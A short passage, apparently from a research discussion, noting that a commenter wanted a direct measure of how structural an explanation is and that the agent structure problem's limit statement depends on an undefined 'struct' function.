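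Gurkenglas hoped for a more direct measure of how structural an explanation is, which would simplify the rest of the conjecture. The agent structure problem also lacks a measure of structure, since every version of the limit statement depends on a struct function that nobody has defined.
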